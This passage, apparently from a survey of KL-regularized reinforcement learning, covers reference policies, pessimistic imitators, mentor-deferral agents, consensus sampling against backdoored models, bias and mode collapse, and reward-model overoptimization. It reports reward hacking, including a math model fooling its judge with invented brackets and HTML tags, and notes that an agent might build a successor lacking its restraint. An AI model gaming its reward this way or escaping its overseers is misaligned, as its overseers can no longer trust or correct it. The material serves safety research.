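Training reports often give KL divergence per token, but a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the text looks more like the reference policy's. Cohen and colleagues tested this by training the teachers further on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence, from 0.04 to 0.02 nats per token for the 10-nat teacher and from 0.08 to 0.04 for the 20-nat teacher. Empty replies were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat teacher and more frequent for the 20-nat teacher.

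Most of the divergence comes from starting the silence, and each further silent turn adds almost none. As the conversation gets longer, the per-token average falls while the behavior stays the same or gets worse. A developer who keeps the per-token limit fixed for longer episodes therefore allows larger switches in behavior. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

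In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier badly wrong. The commenter suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens, since a summary of a silent lesson would look odd. But summarizing cannot increase the divergence between two policies. If a teacher is within 10 nats of Mixtral, it is still within 10 nats after we summarize both policies' transcripts. Penalizing summaries could help only if a separate model predicted summaries of real lessons better than Mixtral's own transcripts do.

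### References that are too sure of themselves

The opposite fault also occurs. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots that learn from a small number of expert demonstrations. A common approach is to train a neural network to predict the expert's action as a normal distribution, then use that network as the reference policy. In a task where a robot hand had to open a door, the network's variance was fairly small near the demonstrated movements and almost zero elsewhere, so it was most confident where it had no data.

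If two normal distributions have different means, the difference contributes

(difference in means)² / (2 × variance of the reference policy)

to the KL divergence. With means one unit apart, this is half a nat if the reference policy's standard deviation is 1, and 5,000 nats if it is 0.01. The gradients that drive training grow in the same proportion as the variance shrinks. In unfamiliar states, the penalty therefore pulls the robot hard toward actions that are little more than guesses. Setting a minimum variance stops the divergence from exploding, but the penalty still pulls toward the same poor guesses.

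Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. This made the penalty much smaller in unfamiliar states, and the robots learned considerably better on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

This is the right correction for learning a skill. For safety, it brings back the weakness in the theorem, because a reference policy that reflects its uncertainty leaves the optimizer free in situations where nobody has shown what is safe. An overconfident reference policy restricts the optimizer there, but to behavior that no expert demonstrated. Neither policy contains the information needed, which is what the trusted people would do in those situations.

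### An imitator that asks

Cohen and colleagues propose getting that information by asking, using an imitator from the earlier paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Like the Bayesian predictor, the imitator keeps a weighted set of models of the person it imitates. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, rather than averaging the models' predictions. A model counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. When the leading models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

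In the office example, suppose there are two leading models with equal weight:

| | Restore a file | Report the fault | Delete the backups | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.60 | 0.395 | 0.005 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

An optimizer needs a budget of 5.3 nats to make the deletion certain when the reference policy is the Bayesian average, but no finite budget is enough when the reference is the pessimistic imitator.

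The guarantee follows directly from taking the minimum. As long as the true model of the person is among the leading ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. For any new policy, then,

KL(new ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(new ‖ person)

so a policy within a given budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the person. This closes the gap in the counterexample. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the leading set is at most α divided by the weight it had at the start.

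The imitator also asks less and less over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if its probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum of those cubes over an unlimited lifetime has a finite expected value. The questions could still go on forever. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

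They tested the imitator in a toy example in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop fitting their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent to choose from. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked the agent about 490 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. Assuming equal starting weights, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes in this example is about 10⁵⁰, which is almost no help in predicting how often such an imitator would ask in practice.

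The method has serious drawbacks for training language models. It requires the set to include the true model of the person, which is unrealistic for a real person, and choosing α requires an estimate of that model's starting weight. It is also intractable at any useful scale, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a reference policy. They mention an ensemble of networks as a possible approximation, but hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the networks might miss the same possibility.

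The optimizer must also be able to decline to act. In the table, the imitator's probabilities for actions add up to 0.8, so a policy that always acts is at least 0.22 nats from the imitator. If the leading models had no actions in common, every policy that acted would be infinitely far away.

### Agreement, mentors and pessimism

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents consensus sampling, a related method that works with existing models. It uses several models and assumes that s of them are safe, without assuming which ones. It draws a reply from one model at random, then computes the reply's probability under every model. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects the reply, it draws another, and after R rejections it returns nothing.

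With three models and s = 2, a reply always passes if all three give it the same probability, but passes only about once in 100,000 tries if one gives it a probability of 0.3 and the others give it one in a million. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe reply is at most R times the average for the safest s models. The main weakness is that overlap can be low, because even harmless language models often give very different probabilities to the same long text. If the overlap is 1%, ten rounds end without a reply 90% of the time.

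The method protects well against one model with a hidden backdoor. It would do less against the weakness in the theorem, because any careful predictor shares that weakness. If every model gives a little probability to the same simple behavior in a new situation, the models agree on it.

Other recent proposals detect unfamiliar states directly instead of relying on the reference policy's probabilities. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) measures how far its current state is from those it has seen before, and asks a mentor for help when the distance is large. Under standard assumptions, it performs nearly as well as the mentor and needs less help over time. The method depends on a distance measure that treats two states as close only if the same behavior suits both.

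*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the open-mindedness of the Bayesian predictor to make an agent cautious. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. When a simple unprecedented event happens, it cannot rule out that −L will follow forever, for the same reason that the predictor in the theorem could not rule out a switch to reward-seeking. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With L at 1,999, a 0.1% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger this.

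If L is large enough, the agent's own optimization provably never triggers a given event before a mentor has done so. But the required L doubles with each bit of the event's complexity, and the bound on how often the agent must defer to a mentor rises in proportion to L. The agent is also not computable. It might build a successor that lacks its restraint, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

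Developers can also make the reward model itself pessimistic, so that it scores unfamiliar replies low instead of overrating them. In experiments reported in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty made policies trained on an ordinary reward model perform much better, but made those trained on the pessimistic one perform worse.

All of these methods except the pessimistic reward rule out actions that no trusted person or model would ever take, including some that people want advanced AI for. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that if we know enough to extrapolate reward to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behavior too, though normal behavior isn't necessarily safe. Another replied that rewards can generalize further than behavior. A person can sensibly reward a system for winning a chess game or curing malaria even if the system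 took steps that person would never have taken.

Cohen and colleagues concede that their remedy limits how far a system can surpass people. They aim for performance that is "decently superhuman" and not catastrophic. Ebtekar and Cohen accept a similar limit, because their agent avoids beneficial novelties along with harmful ones. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can first verify that those mentors are safe.

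## What the reference policy endorses, including its flaws and biases

Even a reference policy that predicted people perfectly would reproduce their mistakes and prejudices, and a model trained with a KL penalty could keep reproducing them without being penalized. Suppose a reference policy makes the nurse a woman in 80% of its stories about nurses, and the reward model scores only plot and style. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty keeps the reference odds between responses with equal rewards. If stories about male and female nurses score equally well, the trained model therefore also makes the nurse a woman 80% of the time, whatever the penalty's weight β.

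*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds for both the standard penalty and one that measures the divergence in the opposite direction. A quantilizer also keeps the split, because it samples the replies above its cutoff in proportion to their reference probabilities.

Real reward models are seldom exactly neutral, and a small β magnifies slight biases. At β = 0.05, the share of female nurses rises from 80% to 92% if every story about a woman scores 0.05 higher, and falls to 60% if every such story scores 0.05 lower. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of continuations, one stereotypical and one not. Leading models scored the continuation that went against the stereotype higher when the subject was race or religion, but scored the stereotypical one higher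 when it was gender or profession. These tendencies canceled out, leaving overall bias scores close to zero. Training on a reward with this gender bias could push the nurse stories further toward the stereotype.

### The price of changing a habit

If the reference policy shows some behavior with frequency p, removing the behavior adds −ln(1 − p) nats of KL divergence, and making it universal adds −ln p nats. Both figures assume that everything else keeps its relative frequency.

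| Frequency under the reference policy | Nats to remove it | Nats to make it universal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.11 |

Removing a flaw that appears in 1% of replies adds almost nothing to the penalty, while removing a habit that appears in 90% of them, such as opening with a compliment, adds 2.3 nats. In the nurse stories, the penalty is the same for equal treatment and complete stereotyping, since moving from 80% women to an even split adds 0.22 nats and so does making every nurse a woman.

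A weak reward may not be enough to suppress a behavior, even when suppressing it adds little KL divergence from the reference policy. Cutting the odds of a behavior a hundredfold takes a reward difference of 4.6β, whether the behavior is common or rare. At β = 0.05 that is 0.23, and the reward model has to apply this difference consistently to a flaw it may barely detect.

Small flaws also add up over many turns. If the reference policy invents a fact in 1% of its turns, it does so at least once in 87% of 200-turn conversations, and removing the flaw from the whole conversation requires a divergence of 2.0 nats from the reference policy. Suppose a judge deducts 0.1 from any transcript that contains an invented fact, and β is 0.05. In one-turn conversations, the best policy lowers the rate from 1% to 0.14%. In 200-turn conversations, it lowers the rate only from 87% to 47%, because the judge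 deducts nothing more after the first invented fact. If the judge instead deducts 0.1 for each invented fact, the rate in 200-turn conversations falls to 24%.

### How variety disappears

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's output because the output that maximizes the objective usually has little variety. Even perfect training would then produce a narrow range of answers.

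In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer earned a reward of 0.75 and a better but rarer one earned 1. The reference policy made the common answer 6.7 times as likely as the rare one. By the formula for the optimal policy, the common answer is still about four times as likely when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, but the rare answer is 22 times as likely when β is 0.05. The two are equally likely only at β = 0.13, so a developer who wants both has to find that value, which varies from pair to pair. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting. With β that low, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same reference probability.

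When correct answers all earn the same reward, as in most mathematics training, no value of β evens out their probabilities. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) consider this desirable. Their target is the reference policy with incorrect answers removed and correct answers kept in their original proportions. They attribute the loss of variety to training that misses this target because it penalizes dropping correct answers only lightly. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this light penalty matters mainly when a model is too limited to match its target, and that a flexible model could match a varied target if the objective specified one.

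Both explanations can apply to a real network, which is flexible but not perfectly so. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows why a small β makes an imperfect network collapse. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time, and the network could learn either a varied policy that is correct 99% of the time or a policy that always gives one correct answer, to which the reference assigned a probability of 0.1%. The varied policy has a KL divergence of 2.2 nats from the reference, and the repetitive one has 6.9. When β is below about 0.002, the repetitive policy scores higher overall because its extra 1% of reward outweighs its larger KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty can counteract but not remove. It proposes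 dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare successes earn more.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested their method on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks them automatically. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and held back 200 for testing. The method lets the developer choose how heavily to penalize the model for dropping correct answers. With a heavy penalty, the model solved more of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts than with any other method they compared, though its success rate on a single attempt was somewhat lower. Variety is useful here because the only proof of a hard theorem may be an unusual one.

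GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the target so that every response above a quality threshold becomes equally likely. When a good response is less likely under the reference policy than the most likely good one, they raise its reward by β times the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. At β = 0.05, a response four times less likely gets a bonus of 0.07. The change improved quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. Because it equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, the share of nurses who are men would depend on how many distinct good stories there are of each kind, and would not necessarily be half.

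A strong penalty can preserve variety if the reference policy has it, but sometimes makes the model much less accurate. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the KL penalty with having the model rehearse different correct solutions it found earlier in training. On a task called PantryPlan, where the reference policy scored 0.91 for diversity, the model trained with a penalty of β = 0.3 scored 0.93 and solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. With rehearsal, it scored 0.56 and solved 80%. On a mathematical task, the model trained with the same penalty scored only 0.10 for diversity and solved 21% of problems, compared with 0.04 and 82% with rehearsal.

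### When minority preferences vanish

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether a trained model would reproduce the proportions in which people prefer different answers. They assume the reward model captures those proportions exactly, so any distortion comes from the training objective.

Suppose 70% of people prefer a recommendation of coffee and 30% prefer tea. In the standard model of such comparisons, the difference in reward between two answers is the log of the odds that people prefer one to the other, here ln(7/3), or 0.85. With β = 1, the optimum multiplies these odds by the reference policy's odds:

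| Reference policy (coffee / tea) | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 70% / 30% | 99.98% / 0.02% |
| 80% / 20% | 90% / 10% | 99.99% / 0.01% |
| 20% / 80% | 37% / 63% | 99.9% / 0.1% |

When the KL penalty's weight β is 1, the trained model reflects people's preferences without distortion only if the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability. In the extreme case, where the reference policy almost never gives the minority's answer, the trained model almost never gives it either. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse* and show that replacing KL with other divergences of the same general form does not remove the bias.

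The right-hand column shows that a low β can also eliminate a minority preference. At β = 0.1, the objective raises the 7-to-3 odds to the tenth power, which eliminates tea even with a neutral reference. With no penalty, the policy gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. It is therefore most reasonable to blame the reference policy for the loss of minority preferences when β is near 1, but developers today often use much lower values.

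Xiao and colleagues measured how uneven real reference policies are by sampling pairs of replies from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and comparing the probabilities of the replies in each pair. One reply was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. This is weaker evidence of preference collapse than it looks because, as the researchers acknowledge, the probability of a text shrinks roughly exponentially with its length. A long reply in favor of coffee can therefore be far less likely than a short one that also favors coffee. To measure how much the reference policy favors an opinion, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the replies that express it.

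Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, which makes the optimal proportions match people's preferences. Used alone, the bonus would reward meaningless text, so they keep the KL penalty for replies to which the reference policy assigns too low a probability. The reference policy therefore still determines which replies count as plausible, but no longer sets the proportions among them. At β = 1, this method reduced the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

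### Keeping the reference policy's wrong answers

A KL penalty also preserves errors that a faulty reward accepts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each, which let them calculate every probability exactly. An automatic checker rewarded the right answer to each problem and one designated wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the right answer 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong. In theory, the KL-penalized optimum keeps that 13% at every β, because the checker rewards both answers equally.

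Without a penalty, training did better than the theory predicts. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell to between 2% and 3%, and accuracy reached 0.978. Because the model uses the same parameters for all 64 problems, learning to avoid a wrong answer on the 63 problems where it earned no reward also made the model less likely to give it on the one where it did. With a KL penalty at β = 0.3, the share of accepted answers that were wrong stayed at its starting value, and accuracy fell to 0.821.

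Preserved errors cause only part of this loss. If 13% of accepted answers are wrong, accuracy can't exceed about 0.87 even when the checker accepts every answer the policy gives. The other five points are lost to answers that the checker rejects, which remain because at β = 0.3 the penalty limits the increase in the odds of an accepted answer to 28-fold.

When the checker instead accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, unpenalized training at one learning rate raised the share of wrong answers by 60 percentage points, so the reference policy's mix of answers was much better than what training produced. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only in cases like this one. Their model has about 100,000 parameters and they planted its errors, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about large language models. The experiment does show that a penalty can preserve mistakes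 that training would otherwise have corrected.

### Bias before and after training

Researchers have found that some social biases in language models survive post-training and that post-training makes others worse. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the choice of reference directly. It studied models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model but has the same optimum as KL-penalized reward. Some of the models used the pretrained model as the reference policy and others used a supervised fine-tuned one, all with β = 0.1.

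The models completed sentences in which a person disclosed a gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier then flagged completions that portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how many percentage points more often completions were flagged for transgender and nonbinary people than for men and women described in binary terms.

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | DPO, pretrained reference | DPO, fine-tuned reference |
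|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

All four models had a larger gap when the fine-tuned model was the reference. With the pretrained reference, the gap clearly shrank in both Pythia models, barely changed in Llama 7B and more than doubled in Llama 13B. The choice of reference evidently matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because training also started from the reference policy. The classifier may also count sympathetic stories about hardship as negative. In one example, Llama 13B went from describing a bigender person's transition to describing their fear of being fired.

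Ovalle and colleagues also measured what DPO itself changed. They took stigmatizing sentences, swapped the group each one described, and checked which version had gained more probability relative to the reference policy. Without bias, the version about transgender or nonbinary people would gain more in half of cases, but it did so in 51% to 92%. These gains are departures from the reference policy, so they were not inherited from it, and the penalty did not prevent them.

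Prejudice about dialect has proved harder to shift in either direction. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) compared how strongly Llama 3 8B associated various personality traits with tweets in African American English and with the same tweets in Standard American English. Three kinds of preference training left the overall pattern in place. Supervised fine-tuning before preference training made the associations harder to change. On tweets with matched meanings, DPO moved the trait scores by an average of 0.175 without fine-tuning and 0.053 with it.

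This is what one would expect if the training data for helpfulness and harmlessness contained little about dialect, so that dialect barely affected the reward. But one of the three methods, ORPO, uses no reference policy, and it changed the pattern somewhat more than the others without removing it. The bias can therefore persist without a penalty for departing from such a policy, because nothing in training counteracts it.

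The evidence on political bias conflicts. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the training data for three open models and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset. They also asked the models about 239 policy statements, collecting 2,160 answers to each. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the data at 0.88. Most of the pretrained models already showed this connection, and it persisted through post-training.

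*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found no average lean in pretrained models. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found them close to neutral, but instruction tuning moved three model families to the left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that pretrained models may appear neutral because they often give incoherent answers to survey questions, and the noise can hide a real lean. Data gathered by Ceron and colleagues are also consistent with a shift during fine-tuning. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data for OLMo 3 and by 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning data. A developer who uses the fine-tuned model as the reference may therefore be choosing a more partisan default than the web provides.

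### Whose conduct sets the default

Each candidate for the reference policy makes a different group's behavior free.

| Reference policy | Whose conduct sets the default | Flaws that incur no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | People whose writing is in the training data, in proportion to how much of it is theirs | Insults, errors and stereotypes at their usual rate in that data |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | The authors of the example answers and the developers who selected them | The tone, politics and blind spots of those answers |
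| Filtered model | The same people as before, minus whatever the filter rejects | Anything the filter misses |
| Earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint | The labelers and reward model behind the earlier training | Any reward hacking learned by then |

Filtering can introduce a bias of its own. If a filter wrongly rejects a fifth of the stories about male nurses and none of the others, the share of female nurses rises from 80% to 83%, and the new split becomes the default. Using an earlier checkpoint as the reference policy can reduce the penalty for hacking. In the three-response example, training at β = 1 raises the rate of hacking from 1% to 12%. If the resulting model becomes the next reference policy, a policy that always hacks is 2.1 nats from the reference instead of 4.6.

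*When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026) derives an identity that makes such choices easier to compare. Replacing one reference policy with another is equivalent to keeping the old one and adding

β × ln( new reference probability / old reference probability )

to the reward of each response. Suppose the pretrained model gives an insulting reply once in 100 times and the fine-tuned model once in 10,000. Switching to the fine-tuned reference then works like deducting 4.6β from the reward for that reply. Choosing a reference policy is therefore a way of designing the reward, though one that applies to thousands of behaviors the designers never looked at.

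No reference policy is neutral. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that a uniform reference distribution turns the KL penalty into a bonus for variety. Such a reference would contain no stereotypes about nurses, but it would make random strings of tokens as likely as sentences. *SAGE*, a method from 2026, keeps a language model as the reference but reshapes it where several lines of reasoning look plausible, to encourage the less common ones more.

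### Frequency and approval

The best argument for deferring to an existing default is that people have already shaped the world to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room without breaking a vase. Nobody has told the robot to avoid the vase, but someone has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if that person didn't care about it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) similarly describes a carpet with no footprints, which suggests that people have chosen to walk around it.

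Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that considers goals Alice might have, simulates what she would have done under each, and favors the goals that best predict the room's present state. In small simulated environments, a robot using it avoided the vase. It also harvested apples without any instructions, because it found apples already in a basket. An impact penalty could not have produced the harvesting, since it only discourages change.

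The argument extends to text. Insulting a colleague by email is easy, yet most work emails contain no insults, which is some evidence that people don't want them there. A pretrained model has learned more of these regularities than any designer could list. Deferring to them is sensible when the alternative is a reward model that doesn't account for them.

However, the algorithm goes beyond frequency by comparing what happened with what would have happened if Alice had wanted something else. The intact vase is informative because a careless person would probably have broken it. The carpets in the same room are much less informative, because they would look the same whatever Alice thought of them. A KL penalty depends only on the frequencies, regardless of what produced them. It would be the same whether the 80/20 split in the nurse stories reflected the proportion of women in nursing or an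 assumption that writers might disown if someone pointed it out. Frequency in text is an even worse guide to approval than frequency in conduct. News reports and novels describe a great deal of fraud and cruelty that their writers condemn, and someone who posts a thousand comments has a thousand times the influence of someone who posts one.

Even the algorithm made mistakes of this kind. In one environment, Alice had used up a battery to keep a toy train running, and the robot inferred that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries. In another, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival gave no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it. The method also requires a model of how the environment works and a hand-written list of features that might matter, neither of which exists for the web.

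How much weight to give the reference policy's proportions depends on the question. If people disagree about drinks, the proportions are a rough poll, though only of people who write online. If the question has a correct answer, there is no reason to preserve the share of people who get it wrong, as the multiplication experiment illustrates. Variety among correct proofs is worth keeping because it helps with search, regardless of people's preferences.

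Designers who know what mix of responses they want can reward the model for producing it. *MaD-RL* (2026) rewards each response by the difference between the target share for its category and the share the model currently produces. If the target is 50/50 and 80% of the model's stories about nurses feature women, each story about a male nurse gets a reward of 0.3 and each story about a female nurse gets −0.3. One version applies this only to correct answers, so that wrong answers can't receive the bonus.

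This works only for biases that somebody measures. Ovalle and colleagues surveyed the bias tests reported for 15 leading families of models. The tests consistently covered bias between men and women, but covered transgender and nonbinary people little or not at all. If nobody tests for a bias, the designers have no reason to set a target for it, and the reference policy's proportions remain the default.

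## What happens when the penalty is tightened, moved or removed

Most of the guarantees so far describe the best policy under some penalty or budget. A training run only moves toward that policy, and developers usually stop it before it gets there. Experiments are needed to find out how a stronger, weaker or missing penalty affects the policy along the way.

### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked the true reward as a policy moved away from its starting point. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO.

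The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. The falling part is called overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each setup. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using runs with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The formulas also imply how much room there is for error. The gold reward is back at its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

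Larger proxy models and more training data raised the peak. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. But reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so 8 nats, for example, doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

Nearly all of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, so as a form of mild optimization it did no more than stopping an unpenalized run early would have done. The penalty increased the proxy reward at any given distance, as expected from the penalized objective, but not the gold reward.

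Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's drift, and they did not know why clipping seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for the length of replies did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

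### Moving the reference

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the path a policy takes away from its reference matters as well as the distance, so developers can choose more than where to stop. They trained models with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each reply's reward with the average for several replies to the same prompt. One of their methods, the *reference reset*, periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy and continues training with the same β.

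In theory, resets should make hacking worse. Each completed round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after i rounds the optimum is

π_ref(y) × exp(i × r(y)/β), rescaled

This is the optimum for the original reference policy with a penalty of β/i. In the three-response example, a second round at β = 1 would raise the hack's probability from 12% to 59%.

The experiments had the opposite result. The table shows how often a gold reward model scored the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts above reference summaries.

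| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped considerably in three of the four models. Neither starting with a smaller β nor lowering it once the reward stopped improving helped as much, so the benefit can't come only from letting the policy move further.

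Ackermann and colleagues attribute the effect to the shape of the reward around the policy. They argue that many hacks are sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change such as odd formatting raises the score without improving the reply. At the start of each round, the reward rose quickly and the gradient was large. If training continued after the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own replies, so the next round started where the reward model was more reliable.

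*Gradient regularization* steers training toward such regions directly, by subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient. To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one mathematics experiment, this raised the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

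The next table compares the methods on two more tasks. In the chat task, the score is how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's reply to a reference reply. In the mathematics task, the reward came from a small language model that had the correct answer, and the score is actual accuracy on GSM8K.

| Regularization | Chat, 0.5B | Chat, 1.5B | Chat, 3B | Math, 0.5B | Math, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
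| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger mathematics model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The KL penalty prevented this, so it is useful against a weak judge, but gradient regularization did better.

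The researchers tuned the strength of each method separately in the chat task, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the models were small, and the theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly between similar replies. The smoothness assumption can fail in mathematics, where one of two nearly identical answers can be right and the other wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method would fail if a broad, flat region of bad replies had high scores, and that it might even push the policy toward that region. The method also doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the reference, so unlike a density-ratio cap, it doesn't bound hidden harm.

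### Correcting the objective instead

A more basic objection is that limiting distance from a reference policy does not correct the flawed reward, which still determines which policy within the limit counts as best. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that staying near the reference policy only restricts optimization of the same proxy and can also rule out valuable improvements.

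The method covers every reward function whose total difference from the proxy is at most δ on each prompt. Training minimizes the policy's largest *regret* across these functions, meaning how much less reward it earns than the best policy for the same function. In the paper's benchmark, the gold reward peaked at 1.43 with this method, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more familiar robust method, which maximizes the worst possible reward, reached only 0.79 because it was too pessimistic.

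The exact solution loses useful evidence by leaving out the reference policy. In the three-response example, the proxy overrates the hack by 4 and is right about everything else, so the true reward lies within δ = 4 of the proxy. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret still hacks 75% of the time and gives the better answer the other 25%, for a true reward of −0.5. A larger δ moves it toward giving all three responses equally often, which still earns less than the reference policy's 0.28. The calculation ignores how rare the hack is under the reference policy, and in this example that rarity is the only evidence against the hack. The practical algorithm keeps some of this evidence because it starts from a trained model and samples its replies.

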